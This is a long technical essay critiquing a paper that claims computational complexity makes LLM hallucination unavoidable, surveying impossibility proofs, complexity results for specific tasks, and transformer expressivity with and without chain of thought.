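Lower bounds generally cannot support a claim about one prompt. For any single yes-or-no question, there is a program that prints the right answer without calculating anything. A lower bound is meaningful only when a program must be able to answer any question in a whole family. Hard problems also have easy cases. If the target in a subset sum problem is one of the listed numbers, a model that finds it there has solved the problem, and its answer is not a hallucination even in the Sikkas' sense. Their claim does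 hold for a single prompt when the required output is too long to write in the steps available, as when someone asks for every string of a certain length.

A model can also decline to answer. The reply "This is too large for me to compute" is neither a wrong answer nor one that happens to be right, so it fits neither of the Sikkas' categories of hallucination. A model that gave this reply to every prompt would be useless, but it would never hallucinate, so it is a counterexample to the claim that models "unavoidably" do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same observation about a model that always says "I don't know". Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that if it answers any question outside its training data, there is some version of the truth under which it is wrong.

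A more useful model could answer small cases and decline large ones. It could decline whenever n is above some cutoff, and reading n from the prompt usually takes little computation. It would not have to work out exactly how hard each task is, which can itself be a hard problem. Kalai and colleagues explain that models guess instead because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how benchmarks score answers, which would be pointless if limited computation caused the guessing.

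### What survives for a single pass

With some repairs, the Sikkas' reasoning gives a valid theorem. It applies to transformers that have a fixed number of layers, a fixed width and fixed numerical precision, and that answer yes or no with the first token they produce. If prompts can be arbitrarily long, there is a yes-or-no problem that an ordinary program can solve in O(N³) steps, where N is the prompt length, but that every such transformer gets wrong on infinitely many prompts.

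With a fixed number of layers and a fixed width, a transformer's forward pass takes O(N²) operations. A Turing machine can simulate the pass with modest overhead, keeping the total well below N³. By the hierarchy theorem, some problem can be solved in O(N³) steps but not within this smaller time bound. Any transformer must get infinitely many prompts for this problem wrong, because otherwise adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves it within the smaller bound.

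This theorem is stronger than Theorem 1 in one respect, because transformers of every size fail on the same problem. Making the model larger can only push the failures to longer prompts. In other respects the theorem is much weaker. The problem is artificial, and the guaranteed failures may all be in prompts too long for any existing model. Extending the conclusion to a task people care about would require a proof that the task takes substantially more than N² steps. The theorem also assumes that the model always answers, and does so after one pass.

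### Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The Sikkas cite Xu and colleagues for the meaning of "hallucination", but not for that paper's main result, a more general impossibility proof. Xu and colleagues assume a function f that gives the one correct output for every prompt. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one prompt.

They then number all the models, at all stages of training, and all the possible prompts. They define f so that its output for the first prompt differs from the first model's answer, its output for the second prompt differs from the second model's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they choose an output for each prompt that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list.

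This is the diagonal argument without a time limit, so extra computation doesn't help. The result applies to reasoning models and to any other program that learns f from examples. Its weakness is that f is constructed only to contradict the models and may not resemble anything a person would ask. Xu and colleagues also state that the theorem does not apply when a model gets information about f from elsewhere, such as a database or a calculator. The theorem also doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities.

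*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument and adds one from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. No program can always answer this question correctly, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a table of corrections would turn it into a program that solves the problem. The paper's version of the diagonal proof for infinitely many errors does not work as printed. It pairs prompt k with the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The proof by Xu and colleagues does not have this flaw.

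Other researchers derive hallucinations from statistics. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied models whose probabilities are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It proves that even if the training data contain no errors, a calibrated model will make up such facts at a rate no lower than the share of them that appear exactly once in the data, minus some terms that are usually small.

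Kalai and colleagues generalized this in 2025 by comparing writing with a simpler job, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Their test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. They proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ,

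where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, the subtracted ratio is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This applies to base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants.

These results concern almost the opposite kind of task from the Sikkas'. Recalling a birthday takes hardly any computation, but there are statistical reasons to expect errors. Kalai and Vempala found no such reasons for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn. They also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

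Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied most directly to Xu and colleagues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but prove that the probability of getting one of those prompts can be made arbitrarily small. For example, suppose prompts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on come up with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A model that fails on every prompt from number 21 onward fails on infinitely many, but the chance of getting one of them is about one in a million.

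Their proof uses a program that memorizes the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. Nearly all the prompts people send are shorter than some length, and only finitely many prompts are that short, so with enough examples the program will have seen almost everything people ask. The data it needs grows exponentially with that length, and Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the program as a practical method. They use it to argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault must be in the data or the algorithm. Since they count computational complexity among the possible faults of an algorithm, the Sikkas' explanation could still be correct. But the point about probability applies to the repaired theorem too, because a program can give infinitely many wrong answers and still have a tiny error rate.

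*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, and has to produce new strings from the same set. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that for any countable collection of possible languages, an algorithm can do this without error after a finite time. The 2026 paper covers larger collections and proves that permitting a higher error rate makes the task possible for more of them, though for some no rate is high enough. These rates depend on what the algorithm can infer from examples, so they don't estimate how often a model would fail for lack of computation.

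## The examples of listing strings and multiplying matrices

Theorem 1 applies only to tasks that take more steps than a model performs. The Sikkas give two examples, listing every string of a given length and multiplying two matrices. Listing the strings takes many steps only because the answer is long, and a model performs another pass for every token of its answer. Multiplying matrices takes far fewer steps than the Sikkas' formula allows, as long as the prompt contains the matrices. The argument works better for tasks that can be stated in a few words but take an enormous amount of computation.

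### Listing and counting strings

Sikka and Sikka begin with a request to list every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. There are n choices at each of k positions, so there are nᵏ strings. They conclude that a language model cannot carry out the task, because nᵏ soon exceeds N²·d.

With two tokens, a and b, and k = 20, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 tokens each. Listing them with a separator after every string takes about 22 million tokens. The request fits in about 30 tokens, so for Llama-3.2-3B the formula N²·d gives 30² × 3,072, or about 2.8 million operations. That is fewer operations than the list has tokens, so by this measure the model can't complete the task.

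However, N²·d is meant to be the amount of computation for a single output token, and the Sikkas compare it with the whole list. The model would need 22 million passes to write the list. At 6.4 billion FLOPs or more per new token, it would use at least 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in total, which is billions of FLOPs for every symbol on the list.

Each token also requires very little work. Listing the strings in alphabetical order is the same as counting upward in binary, with a as 0 and b as 1. Each new string comes from changing the last a in the previous one to b and every b after it to a, so "abb" is followed by "baa". The model only has to look back about 40 tokens to do this, however long the list is.

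The obstacle is the limited space for the answer. Llama-3.2-3B can hold 131,072 tokens, enough for a complete list up to k = 13. A model that can hold a million tokens can reach k = 15. Software could remove this limit by deleting old strings as the model writes new ones, but the list for k = 20 would still take five days at 49 tokens a second, the speed oMLX's benchmark recorded after a short prompt. A model that made one mistake per million tokens would make about 22 mistakes in that list. An ordinary program finishes it in under a second. At k = 60, there are more than 10¹⁸ strings, and listing them is impractical for ordinary programs too.

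The Sikkas say that the same limit applies to "any variant" of the task, such as asking how many such strings there are. This is wrong, because the answer is nᵏ, and working it out doesn't require listing the strings. Computing 2²⁰, for example, takes five multiplications. Squaring 2 four times gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and multiplying the last of these by 16 gives 1,048,576. In general, the number of multiplications grows with the logarithm of k.

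### Multiplying matrices that are in the prompt

The usual method of multiplying two matrices A and B computes each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of A and a column of B in pairs and adding the results. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. For two n × n matrices, the product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications.

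The Sikkas compare n³ with N²·d without considering how long the prompt must be to contain the matrices. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, and each entry takes up at least one token, so N is at least 2n². That means n is at most √(N/2), and n³ is at most (N/2)^1.5, which is less than N² even before multiplying by d. Bigger matrices don't help the argument, because they also make the prompt longer, and N²·d grows faster than n³.

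For n = 100, the numbers are:

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Multiplications in the row-by-column method (n³) | 1 million |
| The Sikkas' budget, N²·d, with N = 20,000 and d = 3,072 | 1.2 trillion |
| FLOPs in an actual pass of Llama-3.2-3B over 20,000 tokens | 266 trillion |

The model has over a million times as many operations available as the task requires. It then uses about 13 billion more FLOPs on each token of the answer, while each entry takes only 100 multiplications and 99 additions. It may still get many of the 10,000 entries wrong, but a shortage of operations would not be the reason.

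The paper also covers matrices that are not square. If A is m × n and B is n × p, the method takes m·n·p multiplications. The prompt has to contain m·n + n·p entries, so m·n·p can never exceed N²/(4n), and the task is within budget for every shape.

Sikka and Sikka write that the model will fail when m, n and p exceed the size of its vocabulary. They do not explain this condition, and the vocabulary size does not appear in N²·d. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Two square matrices of that size would have 33 billion entries, about 250,000 times the number of tokens in the longest prompt the model accepts. Even for a prompt that held both matrices, N²·d would be over a billion times n³.

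### How many steps a matrix product needs

The standard method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations. Volker Strassen published a faster method in 1969. It splits each matrix into four blocks. Multiplying the blocks row by column takes eight block products, but Strassen's method needs only seven, plus some extra additions. The method is then repeated within each block product, on smaller and smaller blocks. Each time n doubles, the work therefore grows about sevenfold instead of eightfold, which gives n^2.81.

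Researchers call the lowest achievable exponent ω and have spent decades lowering its upper bound. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), with help from an AI system that improves programs. Then OpenAI's models proved that ω is at most 9/4. The proof did not spell out an algorithm, but within weeks Pass constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). Like Strassen's algorithm, it repeatedly applies a fixed recipe for multiplying matrices of blocks, but it uses many more blocks.

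On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is also a lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 2.25. Maier (2026) outlines the reasoning in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, applying it repeatedly would shrink a type of network that tests whether all the items on a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate proof allows. According to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof, and two independent checkers accepted it.

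| Result | Exponent | n^exponent for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Row by column | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Best upper bound, August 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| Exact value, November 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which are so large for the newest methods that nobody will use those methods. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic". In practice, people still multiply matrices with the row-by-column method or something close to Strassen's.

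The lower bound matters more for the Sikkas' argument because their theorem requires one. Until November, the best lower bound was a constant multiple of n². The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected a higher exponent to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. OpenAI's paper also proves that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions one makes. For n = 100 that is 15,812, which is fewer than the 20,000 tokens it takes to write down the matrices and tiny compared with the number of operations a model performs.

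### Shortest paths between all pairs of points

The Sikkas' further examples include the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. It starts from a table of direct distances, then takes the points one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether going through that point is shorter than the best route so far. With n points and about n² pairs, this takes about n³ checks.

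If the prompt contains the full table of distances, N is at least about n²/2, even when distances are the same in both directions. Then n³ is at most about 2.8 × N^1.5, again far below N²·d.

Many real networks have few links, so the prompt can be much shorter. Suppose a network has as many links as points, and each link takes three tokens, two for its ends and one for its length. N is then 3n, and n³ exceeds N²·d for Llama once there are more than 27,648 points. But Floyd–Warshall is a poor choice for such a network. Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from one starting point, takes roughly n·log n steps here. With 27,648 points, running it from every point takes about 11 billion steps, which is well within the budget of 21 trillion. A person who asks an agent for directions also wants only one route, and according to *Almost Optimal Multiple Source Shortest Paths and Reachability*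 (2026), finding the distance between two given points takes only slightly more time than reading the network.

For dense networks, there were better grounds for thinking that n³ was the minimum. No one had found a method with a lower exponent in sixty years, and many results in complexity theory assumed that none exists. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption with a method that takes n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm behind the method. The method converts the distance problem into counting triangles in a network without distances. Counting them requires only some entries of a matrix product, and the new algorithm saves time by skipping most of the work for the others.

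Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, lowered the exponent to about 2.993 for arbitrary distances. For a million points, that would save about 10 percent compared with n³ if the constant factors were equal, but they are not. The improvement is useless in practice, but it shows that n³ is not a lower bound for all methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that it is a lower bound only for restricted methods, such as those that follow a fixed sequence of additions and comparisons of distances.

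### Short prompts for enormous tasks

In the matrix and network examples, the prompt grows with the task because it contains the data. The Sikkas' argument becomes much stronger when the prompt gives the size as a numeral. Llama encodes up to three digits as one token, so one extra token can make a number a thousand times larger but adds only about 6.4 billion FLOPs to a pass.

Matrix multiplication can also be such a task. In a prompt of about 50 tokens, a user could ask a model to fill two 100,000 × 100,000 matrices from a particular random-number generator, multiply them and report the largest entry. The row-by-column method takes about 2,000 trillion operations. One pass over the prompt takes about 0.3 trillion, and no practical multiplication method needs anywhere near that few. The answer is a single number, so writing it down adds only a few passes.

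Nobody has proved that this problem has no shortcut, but there is a proof for a more general problem. In that problem, the prompt contains a program and a number t, and the task is to determine whether the program outputs "yes" within t steps. Some programs are easy to predict, but no method can be much faster than t steps for all of them. Such a method would let people speed up every program that takes t steps by predicting its output instead of running it, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. Each extra token in the prompt can make t a thousand times larger, so the time required grows exponentially with the prompt's length.

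If t is a trillion and the prompt is 100 tokens long, one pass of the Llama model performs about 640 billion operations, too few to run the program step by step. A laptop that does a billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. The paper's argument depends on cases like this, where a task is too big for one pass but manageable for an ordinary computer. If t is 10³⁰, the laptop couldn't finish in a practical amount of time either.

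### Petri nets

The hardest task on the Sikkas' list is Petri-net reachability. A Petri net models a process such as a production line. It has places that hold counters, and moves that each remove counters from some places and add counters to others. A move might take one counter from "parts" and add two to "finished goods". (The counters are usually called tokens, but they are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The reachability problem is to determine whether some sequence of moves leads from one given arrangement of counters to another. A vector addition system is the same model written as lists of numbers.

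*Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) and *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021) settled how hard the reachability problem is. In the worst case, the time needed to solve it grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows n³, 2ⁿ and every tower of exponentials of fixed height. In the usual two-input version, A(3, 2) is 29 and A(4, 1) is 65,533, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

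The Sikkas could have developed this example further. They mention it in half a sentence and cite a paper by Jérôme Leroux that proves only that a program can always find the answer eventually. Even so, the hardness result is about the worst case, and small nets are often easy. The difficulty also isn't specific to language models, because the time needed grows too fast for any computer.

### The rest of the list

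The other tasks that Sikka and Sikka mention are a mixture. This table counts a task as hard if the steps it takes can far outgrow N²·d as the prompt gets longer:

| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Petri-net reachability | Proved hard | Grows like the Ackermann function |
| Values of the Ackermann function, listing all subsets of a set | Proved hard | The answer itself is too long |
| Vehicle routing, bin packing, crew scheduling, quadratic assignment, the traveling salesperson problem | Believed hard | NP-hard |
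| Checking all states of a hardware or software design | Believed hard | At least as hard as any NP problem |
| Simulating fluids on a fine grid | Believed hard | Known methods update every cell at every time step |
| Multiplying matrices, shortest paths between all pairs | Not hard | The data make the prompt long enough |
| Joining two database tables | Not hard | At most one comparison per pair of rows |

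The Sikkas mention the Towers of Hanoi puzzle near the end of the paper. It is another task with a long answer, since its shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The complexity of a database join depends on how many tables it combines. Joining two tables of n rows each requires comparing at most n² pairs of rows, which is less than N² if both tables are in the prompt. When a query joins many tables, the result can grow exponentially with the number of tables.

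Fluid simulation is hard to classify because the amount of computation depends on the resolution. In a few words, a user can request a grid with 1,000 cells along each side, which has a billion cells to update at each step. No proof rules out a shortcut. The work that the Sikkas cite here is about "exponential time integration", a technique that uses matrix exponentials to move a simulation forward in time. The name does not mean that the simulation takes exponential time.

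The business problems in the middle of the table are the Sikkas' best practical examples. Quadratic assignment involves placing n facilities at n locations so that goods travel as little as possible. For 20 facilities, the prompt contains two 20 × 20 tables, or 800 numbers, and a pass of Llama over it takes about 5.4 trillion FLOPs. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, about 450,000 for each of those operations. Cleverer methods skip most of them, but every known method becomes unmanageable as n grows.

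This difficulty applies to finding the exact best answer. In bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible, a simple rule gets close. Sorting the items from largest to smallest and putting each into the first bin with room for it uses at most about 22 percent more bins than necessary, plus one. A model needs roughly n² steps to follow this rule.

These problems are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Under the conjecture that P ≠ NP, no such method exists. The conjecture is unproved, though Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he now feels a proof "is not far".

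The Sikkas say that these problems often require exponential time. Until recently, researchers would have supported this with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses with up to three variables, takes at least 2^(εn) steps for n variables and some fixed ε above zero. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the new running time as 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

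*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended this from 3-SAT to searches in general. If a machine can guess a solution and check it in t steps, an ordinary machine can do the search in 2 to the power of O(t·log log t/√log t) steps. This does not always help when the problem is measured, as usual, by the number of points n in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names several problems in which the chosen points have to be connected. Writing that condition as a formula takes about n·log n variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the gain.

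None of this makes the problems easy. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to an older conjecture by Richard Stearns (of the time hierarchy theorem) and Harry Hunt, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are also unusable. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that even with his improvements, a formula with as many clauses as variables must have about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, a number with 127 digits, before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones.

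The refutation does affect the lower bound for attention by Duman Keles and colleagues, which rests on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Because that hypothesis implies ETH, it is false too. The lower bound may still be true, because it only requires that comparing two collections of lists of zeros and ones takes about N² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams include this comparison among the few problems their new algorithm does not speed up.

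## What transformers can compute with one token and with many

The Sikkas compare the number of operations a task needs with the number a model performs, but they leave out the order of those operations. In a single pass, nearly all of the operations run in parallel, and only the layers run one after another. A single pass can therefore do less sequential work than N²·d operations would suggest, while a model that writes many tokens before it answers can do much more.

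### One pass as a circuit of fixed depth

Researchers usually study a single pass by comparing it with a circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this work, defines a circuit as a network of gates without loops. Each gate receives zeros and ones from the input or from earlier gates and outputs a zero or a one. Some gates compute AND, OR or NOT, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

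TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, and a gate may have any number of inputs. One majority gate can decide whether most of a million votes are "yes". Multiplying two matrices, the Sikkas' own example, also fits in fixed depth, because a circuit can do all the multiplications at once and then add up the products for each entry. This kind of task therefore suits a single pass.

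A pass of a transformer falls in TC⁰ if the numbers in it have about log N bits, where N is the length of the prompt. That is enough to store a token's position, which takes 20 bits in a text of a million tokens. Every step in a layer is simple arithmetic that a small circuit of fixed depth can do. Averaging over many tokens is the step that requires majority gates. Joining these circuits layer after layer gives one circuit whose depth depends only on the number of layers, so a longer prompt only makes it wider.

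Real models use the same precision for prompts of every length, which in theory makes them weaker still. A pass with fixed precision and fixed width falls in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and provably cannot compute the result of the vote in the example above.

### A fast task that one pass cannot do

Suppose a prompt lists one-way streets and asks whether someone can drive from A to B. An ordinary program can answer by starting at A and marking every place it can reach. It follows each street at most once, so its running time is proportional to the length of the list. At three tokens per street, a 10,000-token prompt can list about 3,300 streets, and the program needs a few thousand steps. Llama-3.2-3B performs about 99 trillion FLOPs in one pass over that prompt.

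Yet if TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, which is a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer this question correctly in one pass for street networks of every size. NL is a class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several such problems, including this one, solving systems of linear equations, and following the states of a simple machine through a long input. Under the Sikkas' formula, the model would have far more computation than the street problem needs.

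A single pass limits how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that within a pass, each token's list can draw only on lists from the layer below. Information can therefore move at most one step per layer, and a drive across a city may involve far more streets than the model has layers.

A transformer can use each layer to join short stretches of road into longer ones, doubling the distance covered each time, rather than follow the route street by street. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a later proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can solve connectivity in one pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of N. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a model with dozens of layers may have enough depth for quite large road networks. The theory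 doesn't give a size at which the model has to fail.

He and colleagues tested the limit on a cleaner task. Imagine five cups in a row and a list of N instructions for rearranging them, to be followed in order. The model has to name the overall rearrangement, out of 60 possibilities. Drawing on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, the paper puts the best that any single pass can achieve on long lists at the level of guessing, which here means being right once in 60 times. (This again rests on a conjecture about TC⁰.)

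Small transformers solved lists of instructions at every tested length, from 8 to 128, when they had learned to write down the running result after each instruction. When He and colleagues erased those notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models without notes did well only on short lists, though models with more layers could handle longer ones.

Researchers had linked limits of this kind to hallucination more than a year before the Sikkas' paper. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot combine two lookups, such as finding somebody's grandparent from a list of parents, if the family is large enough. The proof is about how much information different parts of the computation must exchange. Looking up two parents takes almost no arithmetic, so counting operations would not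 have predicted the failure.

### Wider networks

Making a network wider increases the number of operations in a pass but not the number of sequential steps. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, studied transformers of infinite width. Such a transformer can approximate any function, but they proved a limit on what it can learn through training.

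Davidovich and Ringel say a model "captures" a task if it learns from examples up to some size and can then handle any larger size after a little extra training, with the number of new examples growing only as the logarithm of the size. The model may still be wrong on a small share of inputs. They proved that an infinitely wide transformer cannot capture a task if every method that is right on nearly all inputs takes substantially more than N³ steps, where N is both the input length and the task size. The limit falls to about N² if very wide finite networks behave like infinite ones, which they consider a reasonable assumption.

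The N³ bound comes from a standard simplified theory of very wide networks, in which the trained model's answer is a weighted comparison of the new input with the training examples. A computer can estimate each comparison in about N³ steps by random sampling. If the model had learned a task, these estimates would solve it in about N³ steps, so the model cannot learn a task that needs more time.

This comes closer than Theorem 1 to what the Sikkas wanted to show, because it covers typical inputs and holds for networks of any width. But total time again doesn't explain all the failures. In the experiments, transformers captured sorting and searching for a three-token string. They failed to capture parsing, as the bound predicts, but they also failed to capture finding the shortest path between two points, which the bound allows. The analysis also covers only single predictions, without intermediate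 tokens.

### The case against reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they describe. They argue that a single reasoning step may require more computation than the model's basic operation provides, and that the token budget is too small for many complex tasks.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about software engineering, answered the first of these in a comment on the programming forum Lobsters. In his view, the paper confuses the prediction of one token with the model's whole output. A processor also does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, yet it can sort a list if it runs for enough cycles. Wayne argued that a language model can likewise solve any problem a program can, given enough tokens.

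The comparison doesn't settle the question, because a processor also has memory for intermediate results, while a transformer has only the text it has written so far. But Wayne is right that a hard task doesn't need hard steps. In each step, a Turing machine reads one symbol per tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves by at most one cell. Even a task that takes 10¹⁵ steps consists entirely of steps like that. If a transformer can do one of them per token and keep track of where it was, the Sikkas' first reason fails.

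### How a transformer simulates a computer

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for any Turing machine that runs for t steps, where t is at most polynomial in the input length, a transformer can do the same computation in t tokens, plus the tokens of the answer. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text never contains a full copy of the tape, so the model has to work out the tape's contents.

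Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and takes three steps:

| Step | Cell | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right (+1) |
| 2 | 1 | b | right (+1) |
| 3 | 2 | c | left (−1) |

To produce the fourth token, the model does the following:

1. It adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1, and finds that the machine is now at cell 1.
2. It looks for the most recent step at cell 1, which is step 2.
3. It reads the symbol from that step, b.
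4. It looks up the machine's rule for its current state and the symbol b, and writes the result as the next token.

The first two steps are the difficult ones because attention computes averages, not sums. At token i, the model can obtain the position x only as x/i, so the same cell gives a different number at each token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, a rescaling that transformers already do. The model also computes 1/i and rescales the pair (x/i, 1/i) to a fixed length. For cell 2, the pairs at tokens 4 and 7 are (2/4, 1/4) and (2/7, 1/7). They point in the same direction as (2, 1), so they are equal after rescaling. Attention can then match the current cell with earlier visits to it, and an extra term in the score favors the latest visit.

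The number of tokens therefore determines what a transformer can do:

| Tokens before the answer | Power, under standard conjectures |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log N | Little more, and still not enough for the street problem |
| About N | Everything a Turing machine does in N steps |
| About N² | Enough for the street problem |
| Any polynomial in N | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. It includes the yes-or-no versions of all tasks that take n³ steps, such as multiplying matrices and finding shortest paths. With enough tokens, transformers can therefore do the cubic tasks on which, according to Theorem 1, a model must hallucinate. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

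They also proved an upper bound. A model that reads N tokens and writes t more does N + t passes. With stored results, each pass compares one new token with at most N + t others, so the total is at most (N + t)² comparisons, which is no more than 2·(N² + t²). An ordinary program can therefore do everything the model does in about N² + t² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. For reasoning models, the Sikkas would have needed this formula, which reduces to their N² when t is 0.

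### Small models and the context window as memory

With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved an early version of this in a 2021 paper. In most such proofs, however, the model's numerical precision or width has to increase as the computation gets longer, so strictly speaking, a longer task needs a different model.

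Li and Wang removed this requirement. In their construction, the number of weights and the precision stay the same for inputs of every length, and only the context window grows. The context window is the recent text that the model can use, and here the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. Li and Wang proved that a model of fixed size with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of memory.

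The easy half of the proof is that a machine with s cells of memory can store the last s tokens, work out the next one and delete the oldest. For the other half, Li and Wang use the Post machine, a computer whose only memory is a queue. It removes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back, just as tokens leave and enter the window. The contents of a tape can circulate through the queue without being lost.

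When a model uses a sliding window, the context limit restricts its memory, but it can still write far more tokens than the window holds. This matters because many tasks need much more time than memory. For example, a Sokoban puzzle, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, can take an enormous number of moves, but a program solving it only has to keep track of where the player and boxes are.

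This construction is slow because the model may need about s tokens for each step of the original machine, while it waits for the right symbol to come around. In a second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduced this to about s^(6k/K) tokens per step, where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of layers times the number of attention heads per layer. (A head is one of several copies of the attention step that run in parallel.) Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so K is 672. For a machine with two tapes and the model's full window of 131,072 tokens, the exponent is 12/672, or about 0.018, so each step takes about 1.2 tokens instead of 131,072, ignoring constant factors.

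In this design, each token attends only to a few earlier ones at fixed distances, and the work per token stays the same however long the text gets. A transformer can thus be a universal computer even if it does a fixed amount of work per step, as Wayne's processor does.

Another objection to these proofs is that they generally assume an idealized "hard" attention, in which a token takes information only from the best match, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every earlier token some share. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, gave a construction with softmax and rounded numbers. Its width and number of layers grow with the logarithm of the running time. The 16-bit format that many models use is precise enough for this construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate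 that earlier constructions can break at small context lengths even with 32 bits.

Brösamle and Eckstein also analyzed models that stop from time to time, write a summary and continue from the summary alone. The context then needs to be only as long as the memory the computation uses, but the number of tokens is still proportional to the computation's running time.

### How many tokens a hard task needs

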